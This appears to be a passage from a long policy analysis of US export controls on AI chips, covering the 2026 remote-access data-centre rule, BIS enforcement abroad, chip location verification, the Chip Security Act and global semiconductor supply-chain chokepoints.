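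The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives barred companies access to more than 12 million TPP. It does not forbid a Chinese company to log in. The headquarters test determines which companies are barred for this purpose. BIS will judge applications case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, expects about a hundred more a year.

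The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country quotas and an exception for small orders. The quotas would have limited how much computing power a country could import, whereas the new provision depends on who uses the computing power. A German data centre with 100,000 chips and no Chinese customers needs no licence under section 744.24, but one with 1,000 chips might need one if it has Chinese customers.

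The threshold is much lower than earlier ones. According to the National Law Review article, 758 H100s exceed it, as do 334 of the newer B200s or five racks of GB200s. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year. Under the May 2025 guidance, exporters were to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas a cluster of 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, not counting cooling. Both rentals the Wall Street Journal described would now need licences, since Indosat's 32 racks have a total TPP of about 83 million and 300 eight-chip H100 servers would have about 38 million.

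### One customer or all of them?

Lawyers disagree on whether the limit of 12 million TPP at a data centre applies to each barred company or to all of them together. Katten describes the limit as applying to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company" and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. WilmerHale says BIS counts the combined access that all such companies receive at a data centre. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule "does not clearly resolve" the question.

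The rule is better read as counting all barred customers together. The test concerns what the data centre provides, and most of the law firms' summaries describe access for the plural "companies". The rule defines "aggregate TPP" as the sum for a group of chips, and none of the firms mentions dividing this sum by customer. Counting each customer separately would also defeat the rule's purpose, because a single site could rent 700 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies, 14,000 chips in all, without a licence.

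This is not conclusive. In American legal drafting the plural normally includes the singular, and courts hesitate to punish someone for breaking an ambiguous rule. BIS could clarify this with one sentence after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Until then, an operator that adds up all its barred customers is safe on either reading.

### What 12 million TPP can do

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training:

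operations per second = 12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10¹⁷

That is a theoretical peak. At 40% of it, a cluster would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds), close to the 10²⁵ at which the EU's notification duty begins. The table shows how long the same cluster would need to train some well-known models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the other two are based on details the developers published.

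| Model | Training operations | Time on a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

Nobody could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 within the limit. But DeepSeek-V3, which was among the strongest published models of its time, could be trained within it in a few months. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, however, which have a total TPP of 32 million, so renting the same cluster today would require a licence. These figures cover only the final training run, and developers use a great deal of computing power on experiments beforehand.

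The threshold measures how much computing power a company can use at one time, not its total use. A company can run 750 H100s for years without exceeding it, whether to adapt an existing model or to run a finished one for customers, but a company that needs 2,000 chips for a single week exceeds it.

### What the seller has to know

The EAR already let officials infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. The new rule also requires the supplier to obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the question before shipping.

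According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains or helps train models for a barred company, or provides models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and sells a bank in Shanghai access to its chatbot, the data centre may be providing computing power for the bank, even though the start-up is not barred. BIS will have to explain whether all 1,000 chips count towards the threshold or only the share used to answer the bank's questions.

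Suppliers also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign products. The *de minimis* exemption for goods with little American content does not apply if the supplier knows the chips are going to a forbidden use.

The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. It could help an online shop, or a social-media company that chooses videos for its users. The system must do nothing else, and anything that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier has to give BIS the customer's name, the total TPP and the results of its checks. Katten noticed that the rule's preamble nevertheless gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The binding text would normally prevail over the preamble, though few companies will want to rely on that. A practical weakness is that a company can quickly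 switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

### Chips that are already installed

Most rented chips were in place before the rule. If a German operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers in 2024 and signs a contract in 2027 to rent 1,000 of them to a Shanghai company, no chip moves, but BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. The EAR already define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The operator therefore needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must now warn recipients about this requirement in advance when a shipment needs no licence.

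BIS has a weaker legal basis for restricting rentals that were already running on 19 November. An operator that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to barred companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) if it wants to continue. But an operator that carries on as before neither ships anything nor changes how its chips are used, and WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated penalty, "future export restrictions", suggests that BIS means to pressure operators by threatening their supply of new chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that operators do not know what happens if they apply and BIS fails to decide by the deadline.

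### Was it illegal all along?

BIS also announced a new reading of its October 2023 rule. It now maintains that a chip was always "for" a Chinese company if that company bought it, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, some rentals that everyone had treated as lawful involved violations as far back as 2023, and BIS has invited the companies involved to report themselves.

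A data centre now has to pass two tests, which catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to barred companies | TPP rented | Share | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600, by one company | 9.5 million | 100% | Yes, under the 2023 rule |
| 10,000 | 1,000, by one company | 15.8 million | 10% | Yes, under the 2026 rule |
| 10,000 | 500 each, by two companies | 15.8 million | 10% | Yes, if they count together |
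| 10,000 | 500, by one company | 7.9 million | 5% | No |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the history supports this. If renting had been illegal since 2023, BIS would have had little need to ask for comments on it that October, to warn only about weapons and military intelligence in 2025, or to press Congress for authority over remote access. But the new reading is at least arguable in the clearest cases. A seller who ships a cluster to a shell company in Johor, knowing that one Chinese developer will use all of it, is supplying that developer in any ordinary sense. If INF Tech used most of the computing power at Indosat's site, BIS could now argue that the supplier had needed a licence.

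NVIDIA seems to have anticipated a limit of one half. Shortly before the rule, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reported that the company had told operators to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their business. One foreign provider said the limit would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Staying at 49% would satisfy the reinterpreted 2023 rule if NVIDIA measured business by computing power, but the reports describe a share of revenue. It would not satisfy the new rule at any site with more than about 1,550 H100s.

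### Five countries and the Emirates

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When it reviews an application, it looks at the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country's officials cooperate with BIS, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article. This gives the five governments a reason to tighten their own rules. BIS can also add more countries to the group.

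US-headquartered companies are excluded from the licence requirement and instead file monthly reports naming the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. But this exclusion does not extend to section 744.24. An American cloud provider can import 10,000 chips into Johor without a licence but need one to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing.

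The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment. Most shipments there require a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, but chips need no licence if the recipient and all the users are on an approved list. According to CustomsMobile, the approvals for the Emirati AI company G42 and for Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The short period lets Washington keep checking on both companies. The data-centre rule still applies to them, so an approved Emirati company that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers would need a licence.

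### The gaps that remain

A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of several places. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a physical or digital connection so that they work as one. This should stop most attempts to split the training of a large model across sites, because the sites have to exchange results constantly. It is less clear whether the rule counts sites together if they belong to unconnected operators and only the customer's software joins them.

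Running finished models is easier to split up. Twenty sites can each hold a copy of the same model and answer different users without exchanging data, and no operator needs to know about the other nineteen. A company using those sites would have 14,000 H100s in total without exceeding the limit at any site. But replacing all the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate would take about 1,600 separate sites, and each site could serve only one such customer if the limit applies to barred companies' combined use.

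Ownership is probably the easiest thing to disguise. The Malaysian company with three local directors would look local to an operator that checked only its registration papers. The rule tells suppliers to find out about indirect ownership and control, which BIS says is meant to catch restructurings and spin-offs. However, the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls the company. If BIS is not, a Chinese developer can move its overseas business into a genuinely separate Singaporean company, which may then rent as much computing power as it likes until it provides models to the developer it left.

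The rule is hard to enforce on some chips. Nearly every advanced chip is subject to the EAR, but an operator that smuggled its chips in, or that uses Chinese ones, has already given up on getting American approval, so it has less to fear from export restrictions. An operator with a full data centre and no plans to expand also has less to fear, but it becomes more vulnerable as its chips age and customers want newer ones.

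The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country has not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a cluster in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close this gap. It is the least dangerous of the gaps, since American officials can enter the building and demand the records, but no general rule yet requires the provider to check who the customer is.

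Everywhere else, BIS depends on records that the operator keeps. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses and who pays the bill, but it usually cannot see what the customer is computing. It also has a financial incentive to accept plausible documents from a customer that pays well. The presumption of knowledge applies to operators who refuse to answer, but not to those who give a false answer that looks complete. BIS would need informants, financial records or the host state's help to detect false answers, and it would also have to be willing to investigate. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce a rule that other departments wrote for it, and notes that President Trump successfully pressed NVIDIA's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week after the rule appeared.

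### Objections to the rule

Operators complain mainly about the work of measuring every barred customer's use across connected sites, looking into their customers' customers, and renegotiating contracts that give them no right to ask. An honest operator in Europe has to do this work even if it has no Chinese business, because its supplier must ask anyway. The usual reply is that banks already identify the owners behind their corporate clients, and that someone renting out a cluster worth more than $15 million can afford to do the same. That is fair for large clusters with a few long-term tenants, but less convincing for a cloud provider with thousands of small customers, any of whom might resell what they rent.

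A more serious objection is that the rule could help Chinese chipmakers. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, expects the rule to raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, but says that as a result Chinese chipmakers "have the whole Chinese market". The consultant Paul Triolo told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer NVIDIA's chips and that domestic suppliers cannot keep up with demand, though this could start to change in 2027. While supply is short, a developer that loses its cluster in Johor cannot simply replace it with Huawei chips. Once supply catches up, the rule would do much less harm to Chinese developers, and American companies would lose sales.

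Renting also gives Washington more control than selling, because a provider can quickly cut off a tenant but can't recall a chip it has sold to a buyer in Shenzhen. Some rental under licence might therefore be preferable to a ban that pushes developers towards smugglers, and case-by-case review allows it. But cutting off a tenant does not recover a model it has already trained, so the licence conditions would have to cover what the tenant does with the chips, which is what the provider finds hardest to see.

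China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An operator in Johor with assets in China could also face a lawsuit there under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law if it evicts a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS.

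## How are violations abroad found and punished?

BIS can fine a foreign company or put it on the Entity List without asking anyone abroad. But it needs permission to enter the company's warehouse, and it needs the police of the country the manager is in to arrest him.

| Step | Who acts | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Searching US export records | BIS | Nobody |
| Getting records kept abroad | BIS asks, or local investigators compel | The company, or the host state |
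| End-use check on foreign premises | BIS officer | The company and normally the host government |
| Search, seizure or arrest | Local police or customs | The host state |
| Extradition | Local courts and ministers | The host state |
| Fine | BIS | Nobody, until BIS tries to collect it abroad |
| Entity List entry | BIS with other US agencies | Nobody |

### Exporter records

Before a controlled chip leaves the United States, the exporter must file an electronic record of the parties, product and destination, which BIS can search. The EAR also require the parties to a controlled transaction to keep records for five years and produce them on request. An American company that refuses can expect a subpoena, but a reseller in Jakarta can ignore the request if it is willing to risk losing its American supplies.

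Export filings show what left the country. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, they accumulate over time without showing which chips are still at a site, so an inspector may arrive without knowing how many to expect. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia usually produces no US export filing, so BIS has to learn about it from the manufacturer, a bank, a competitor or an unhappy employee.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes BIS specialists using spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records by hand for suspicious shipments. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the bureau's own guide to choosing high-risk shipments.

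### End-use checks

In an end-use check, a US official visits the foreign premises to see whether the goods are there and what the buyer is doing with them. BIS first notifies the company, the host government or both. An export control officer, usually posted at a US embassy, arranges the visit, compares the equipment with the paperwork and recommends a rating. The rating is "unverified" if the officer cannot complete the check, for example because nobody will let the officer in.

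BIS can put pressure on a government that delays a visit to a company. Under a policy of October 2022, it can place the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, which makes suppliers more cautious and removes some licence exceptions. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List. China's Commerce Ministry, which has to approve visits there, soon allowed more of them, and BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List that December.

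The *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025, which works out to roughly 135 checks each for the year. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas.

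The Inspector General's auditors found that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items. That figure covers all controlled exports, most of them harmless, and a few visits to large data centres could account for many AI chips. The auditors' findings on follow-up are more worrying. Officers could not complete 94 of the 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Staff never put 15 of the parties involved on an internal watch list, and took more than a year to add another 23. These checks predate the recent hiring and did not target AI chips, but the same office also chooses which AI chip checks to make.

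Advance notice also gives a dishonest company time to prepare. The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried copied serial-number labels, and prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present against names submitted beforehand, look for tampered labels and switch the machines on, a test that a replica cannot pass.

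### Staff, money and time

The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that the unit's staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The request would also raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. It would increase the bureau's total budget from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

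The unit's 2026 budget is less than a quarter of the $510 million in servers that Super Micro's former managers allegedly sent to China within a few weeks. How large the unit should be is less clear. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

More staff might also shorten the cases. The Inspector General reported that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, and that it had closed only 7 of the 290 cases it opened on Russia and Belarus in the audit period. By the time a case closes, the chips will have done most of their useful work. The usual time limit for bringing an export case is five years, so a slow investigation can also end too late for a case to be brought.

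### Arrest and extradition

If a suspect is abroad, US prosecutors can wait for him to travel somewhere he can be arrested, or ask the host state to extradite him. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore and Malaysia but none with China or Taiwan. Even with a treaty, courts normally extradite only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a condition called *double criminality*, and selling servers to a buyer in Shanghai without an American licence may not be a crime outside the United States.

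When an export violation is not a crime in the country where a suspect is arrested, US prosecutors can sometimes seek extradition for a related fraud instead. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States in December 2018. Canada had no matching sanctions on Iran, so her lawyers argued that she had done nothing criminal under Canadian law. The judge disagreed because she was accused of deceiving a bank, which is fraud in Canada too. She still fought extradition for almost three years and went home in September 2021 after a deal with US prosecutors. China had detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them when she left.

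Malaysia has also faced retaliation for cooperating. In March 2021 it extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean accused of laundering money to buy luxury goods for his country, and North Korea broke off diplomatic relations within days. Malaysia could manage without North Korean trade, but China is its largest trading partner, so a Malaysian minister asked to extradite a well-connected Chinese executive would be risking much more.

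### Fines

BIS can impose a civil fine on a foreign company on its own. According to its annual report, civil and criminal penalties totalled about $324 million in calendar year 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, of which Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million in a single settlement. In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for $252 million, more than twice the 2025 civil total, over chipmaking equipment sent to a listed company.

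Both are American companies with a lot to lose. The 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025 are also a poor measure of how many chip smugglers BIS catches, because they include people who sent guns to Mexico and a man who filed false export papers for a stolen-car ring.

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal deal, or about $374,000 for a small one, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that this was too low to deter. Whether he is right depends on the odds of having to pay:

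break-even chance of paying = profit from the deal ÷ fine

The broker who sold $180 million worth of servers for $230 million made $50 million before expenses. His maximum fine would be $460 million, so he would lose money on average if his chance of being fined that much exceeded about 11%. For the broker who charged $103 million for $50 million worth, the threshold is 26%. Epoch AI's central guess was that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, but far fewer cases end in a fine, let alone the maximum. The threat of prison adds some deterrence for anyone the United States can arrest.

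A shell company has no assets to pay a fine with. Courts in most countries also refuse to collect another state's penalties, so BIS depends on finding money or property that American courts can reach. A fine is therefore a much more serious threat to a multinational manufacturer than to the Singaporean trader.

### Listing

BIS usually turns to the Entity List when it cannot arrest a company's staff or collect a fine from the company. A committee of US agencies can add a party by majority vote if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the party threatens US security or foreign policy. This standard is much lower than the one a prosecutor must meet, and the company gets no hearing before it is listed. Foreign suppliers mostly comply with a listing because they want to keep their own access to American technology.

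BIS can list foreign parties without any other government's consent, but it may still hold off for diplomatic reasons. It listed 142 parties in 2025 but none between October of that year and Megaspeed's listing in November 2026, a gap that coincided with the trade truce with China.

A listed trader can start again under another name within days. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald says that smugglers' shell companies disappear after the chips have left. Listing such a company afterwards achieves very little. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover a listed company's subsidiaries, but not a new firm nominally owned by a friend. BIS has also listed addresses, starting with eight in Hong Kong in June 2024, so that any company using one of them needs checking, but companies can change offices cheaply too.

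A listing should hurt a data-centre operator such as Megaspeed more than a broker who works from a rented office, provided that suppliers recognise any new names the operator uses. The operator has a building, a grid connection and thousands of installed chips. It needs a licence to transfer those chips to a new company, and it will eventually want newer ones.

### What Singapore and Malaysia do

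Singapore enforces multilateral export controls. Its government said in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but would not tolerate companies using their links with Singapore to evade them. The fraud charges against three men that month fit this position because they were brought under Singapore's own law, which sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for the offence. But the fraud law does not cover a buyer who tells the truth to a careless supplier, because he has deceived nobody.

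Singapore police joined BIS agents at Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, which gave the visit a local legal basis that the Americans lacked on their own. Singapore's economy depends partly on attracting both Western suppliers and Chinese customers, so it has good reason to punish people who make its invoices untrustworthy but little reason to adopt the whole US embargo.

Malaysia went further in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. This gives customs officers a basis in Malaysian law to stop a shipment from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. The rule does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Johor, which Malaysia regards as ordinary business and has worked hard to attract.

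The disclosure duty that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 could help detect chips that go missing after import. A site that declares 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers could draw up to 10.2 megawatts from them. If its meter never reads above 2 megawatts, the servers are either idle or elsewhere. However, Malaysia would hold these figures and might not share them with BIS.

Washington already rewards foreign governments' cooperation in licence reviews, and BIS says recent trade agreements with several countries require them to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. After the Super Micro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged the Commerce Department to consider pausing licences for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore, as Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports. The threat of a pause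 may encourage stricter policing, but imposing one would remove much of a host government's incentive to help.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that could prove its location would reduce the need for these visits. Advanced AI chips already each contain a unique secret key that they can use to prove their identity. In *delay-based location verification*, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

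The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. The round trip therefore sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km. The chip is probably much closer, because cables bend and routers and the chip itself take time. For a landmark in Singapore, the limits look like this:

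| Round trip | Maximum distance | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, perhaps in Johor |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in mainland China |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Very little, since both Johor and Shenzhen are inside the circle |

The method can thus prove that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside, because a slow reply from Shenzhen looks the same as one delayed by a congested network in Johor. Servers close to the data centre set tighter limits on where the chip can be, and using several can narrow down the area. Near a border, the servers have to be very close. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within roughly a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

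A valid reply does not identify who is using the chip, so the test cannot detect a Shanghai company renting it over the network. The test also works only on chips that are installed and connected, and smugglers mostly move chips before that point. A rule could address this by setting a date by which every exported chip must report from its declared site. BIS would then learn within weeks that a shipment had gone missing, although the chips might already be in China.

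### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could use to monitor their chips across data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company was developing a way to check a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, and others had already built a rudimentary version for the H100. On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to appear before Congress, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use the tool. The company will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000.

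The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's trade association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. Still, NVIDIA's November announcement makes the trade association's objection hard to maintain.

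On 4 December 2026 the Act was still a bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for decades, and the president had to sign it. In November the administration commented on the proposals without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

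The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to alert the government if they suspected that chips had reached barred users. The Act does not prescribe a signal method for location tracking. According to Infobae, site inspections or sworn company statements could also satisfy it. Smugglers already forge documents much like a buyer's sworn statement, so much depends on how strictly Commerce writes the rules.

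### Registers, random checks and informants

Signal checks are fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The servers' annual cost is less than the price of one cluster at the November rule's threshold. The alternatives are attractive mainly because they need no new functions on the chip and can start sooner.

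The simplest way to track chips abroad is a register of their serial numbers and owners, updated at each sale. Inspectors would know which chips to look for and could spot two companies claiming the same one. But resellers abroad would have to report sales honestly, and some host governments might object to a foreign register of their companies' property.

A register also makes random checks possible, and these need surprisingly few chips:

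chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ, where n is the number of chips checked

If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At Megaspeed, the unexplained difference was about 37% of the chips imported, and if that share were missing, checking ten would give a 99% chance. These odds hold only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers and can be sure that each chip is genuine. Replicas with copied labels could pass inspection unless each chip has to authenticate itself with its secret key.

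Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would disturb a data centre very little, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips. A good smuggler could easily return one chip in time, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours, but getting 50 chips through customs by the deadline would be much harder.

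With video inspections, the officer does not have to travel. Staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a prerecorded or computer-generated video as live. Private auditors could conduct these inspections, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

None of these checks identifies the person behind a front company, but informants can. Two senators proposed in 2025 to pay them 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. On a fine the size of Cadence's, that would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million, enough to tempt a well-paid manager. The host state's consent is unnecessary if the informant comes forward voluntarily. But a shell company with no assets can't pay a fine, so rewards for exposing small traders would have to come from a separate fund.

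### Spoofing, privacy and trust

Critics of location verification say that smugglers will fake the signal. Adding delay is easy, but it only makes a chip look farther away, and repeated failures are likely to prompt an inspection. Faking a shorter distance is harder. A smuggler with a private high-speed line could fool a system that judges distance by typical internet delays, but not one that relies on the speed of light. Radio links and newer hollow-core fibre carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, about 50% faster than ordinary fibre. A cautious verifier would assume that speed, so a 10-millisecond round trip from Singapore would place the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

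The remaining attacks need more skill. Someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer location checks from Johor while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A state might be able to do either. Ansari argues that it is sensible to require hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times unless he found a flaw common to all the chips.

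Privacy is less of a problem for a delay test alone, which shows a rough distance and never touches the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence collects more because NVIDIA originally built it to monitor chip performance. A cloud provider may not want its supplier, or US auditors, to know how busy its machines are. NVIDIA could address much of this concern by separating the location check from the rest of the monitoring.

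Buyers' trust is harder to restore. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had any. A delay test cannot switch a chip off, and the Chip Security Act would not require a shut-off function. But Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. A buyer in Jakarta who accepts the delay test may reasonably ask whether a licence check will follow, and independent engineers can reassure him only about the software he has today. He will probably buy anyway while Chinese alternatives are scarce.

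## How far can one state control a supply chain that many states share?

Buyers accept American conditions on AI chips because they cannot easily get comparable chips made without American technology. But the United States depends on other countries to produce the chips. NVIDIA designs its processors in California, the foundry TSMC makes them in Taiwan on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and China refines many of the metals. The United States can therefore keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China only if several other governments agree or their companies obey American rules anyway.

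### Who makes what

| Step | Leading suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon and Biren, with weaker chips |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Empyrean, Primarius |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | SMEE, whose most advanced model is not confirmed in production use |
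| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | SMIC, using older lithography |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, not yet in mass production |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (United States) | JCET and others |
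| Critical minerals | Few large refiners outside China | About 90% of refined rare earths, nearly all gallium |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Packaging joins the memory and the processor into one component. Chinese companies work at every step, but the House Select Committee on the CCP finds that they still lag foreign suppliers in most of the machines needed for the most advanced chips and have almost no HBM of their own.

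The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, where only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a longer wavelength. The best of them, immersion machines, shine it through a film of water to sharpen the image. A factory can print finer lines with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins some chips.

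### When a bottleneck gives power

A supplier can only deny a buyer something the buyer cannot get elsewhere, and a government can only use a foreign supplier's position if that supplier's own government cooperates or the supplier obeys anyway. Both conditions held for EUV. During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was waiting for an EUV machine that contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a pro-Trump newsletter, US officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, the Dutch export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine. The House committee reports that China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. (Chipmakers label their manufacturing generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.)

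Bottlenecks also wear away. A rough way to think about it is:

years of shortage = years needed to build a substitute − years covered by stock

If a country needs ten years to develop its own lithography machines and has bought enough foreign ones to last six, it faces four years of shortage. Stockpiling machines is especially useful because they can work for decades with repairs, while a factory uses up memory chips and metals. If buyers expect a control, they have time to build such stocks before it takes effect.

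Controls also increase demand for substitutes. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing had subsidised its chip industry for years before 2022. But a Chinese factory that used to prefer American machines now has to consider that it may lose access to spare parts.

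### What Dutch and Japanese companies may still do

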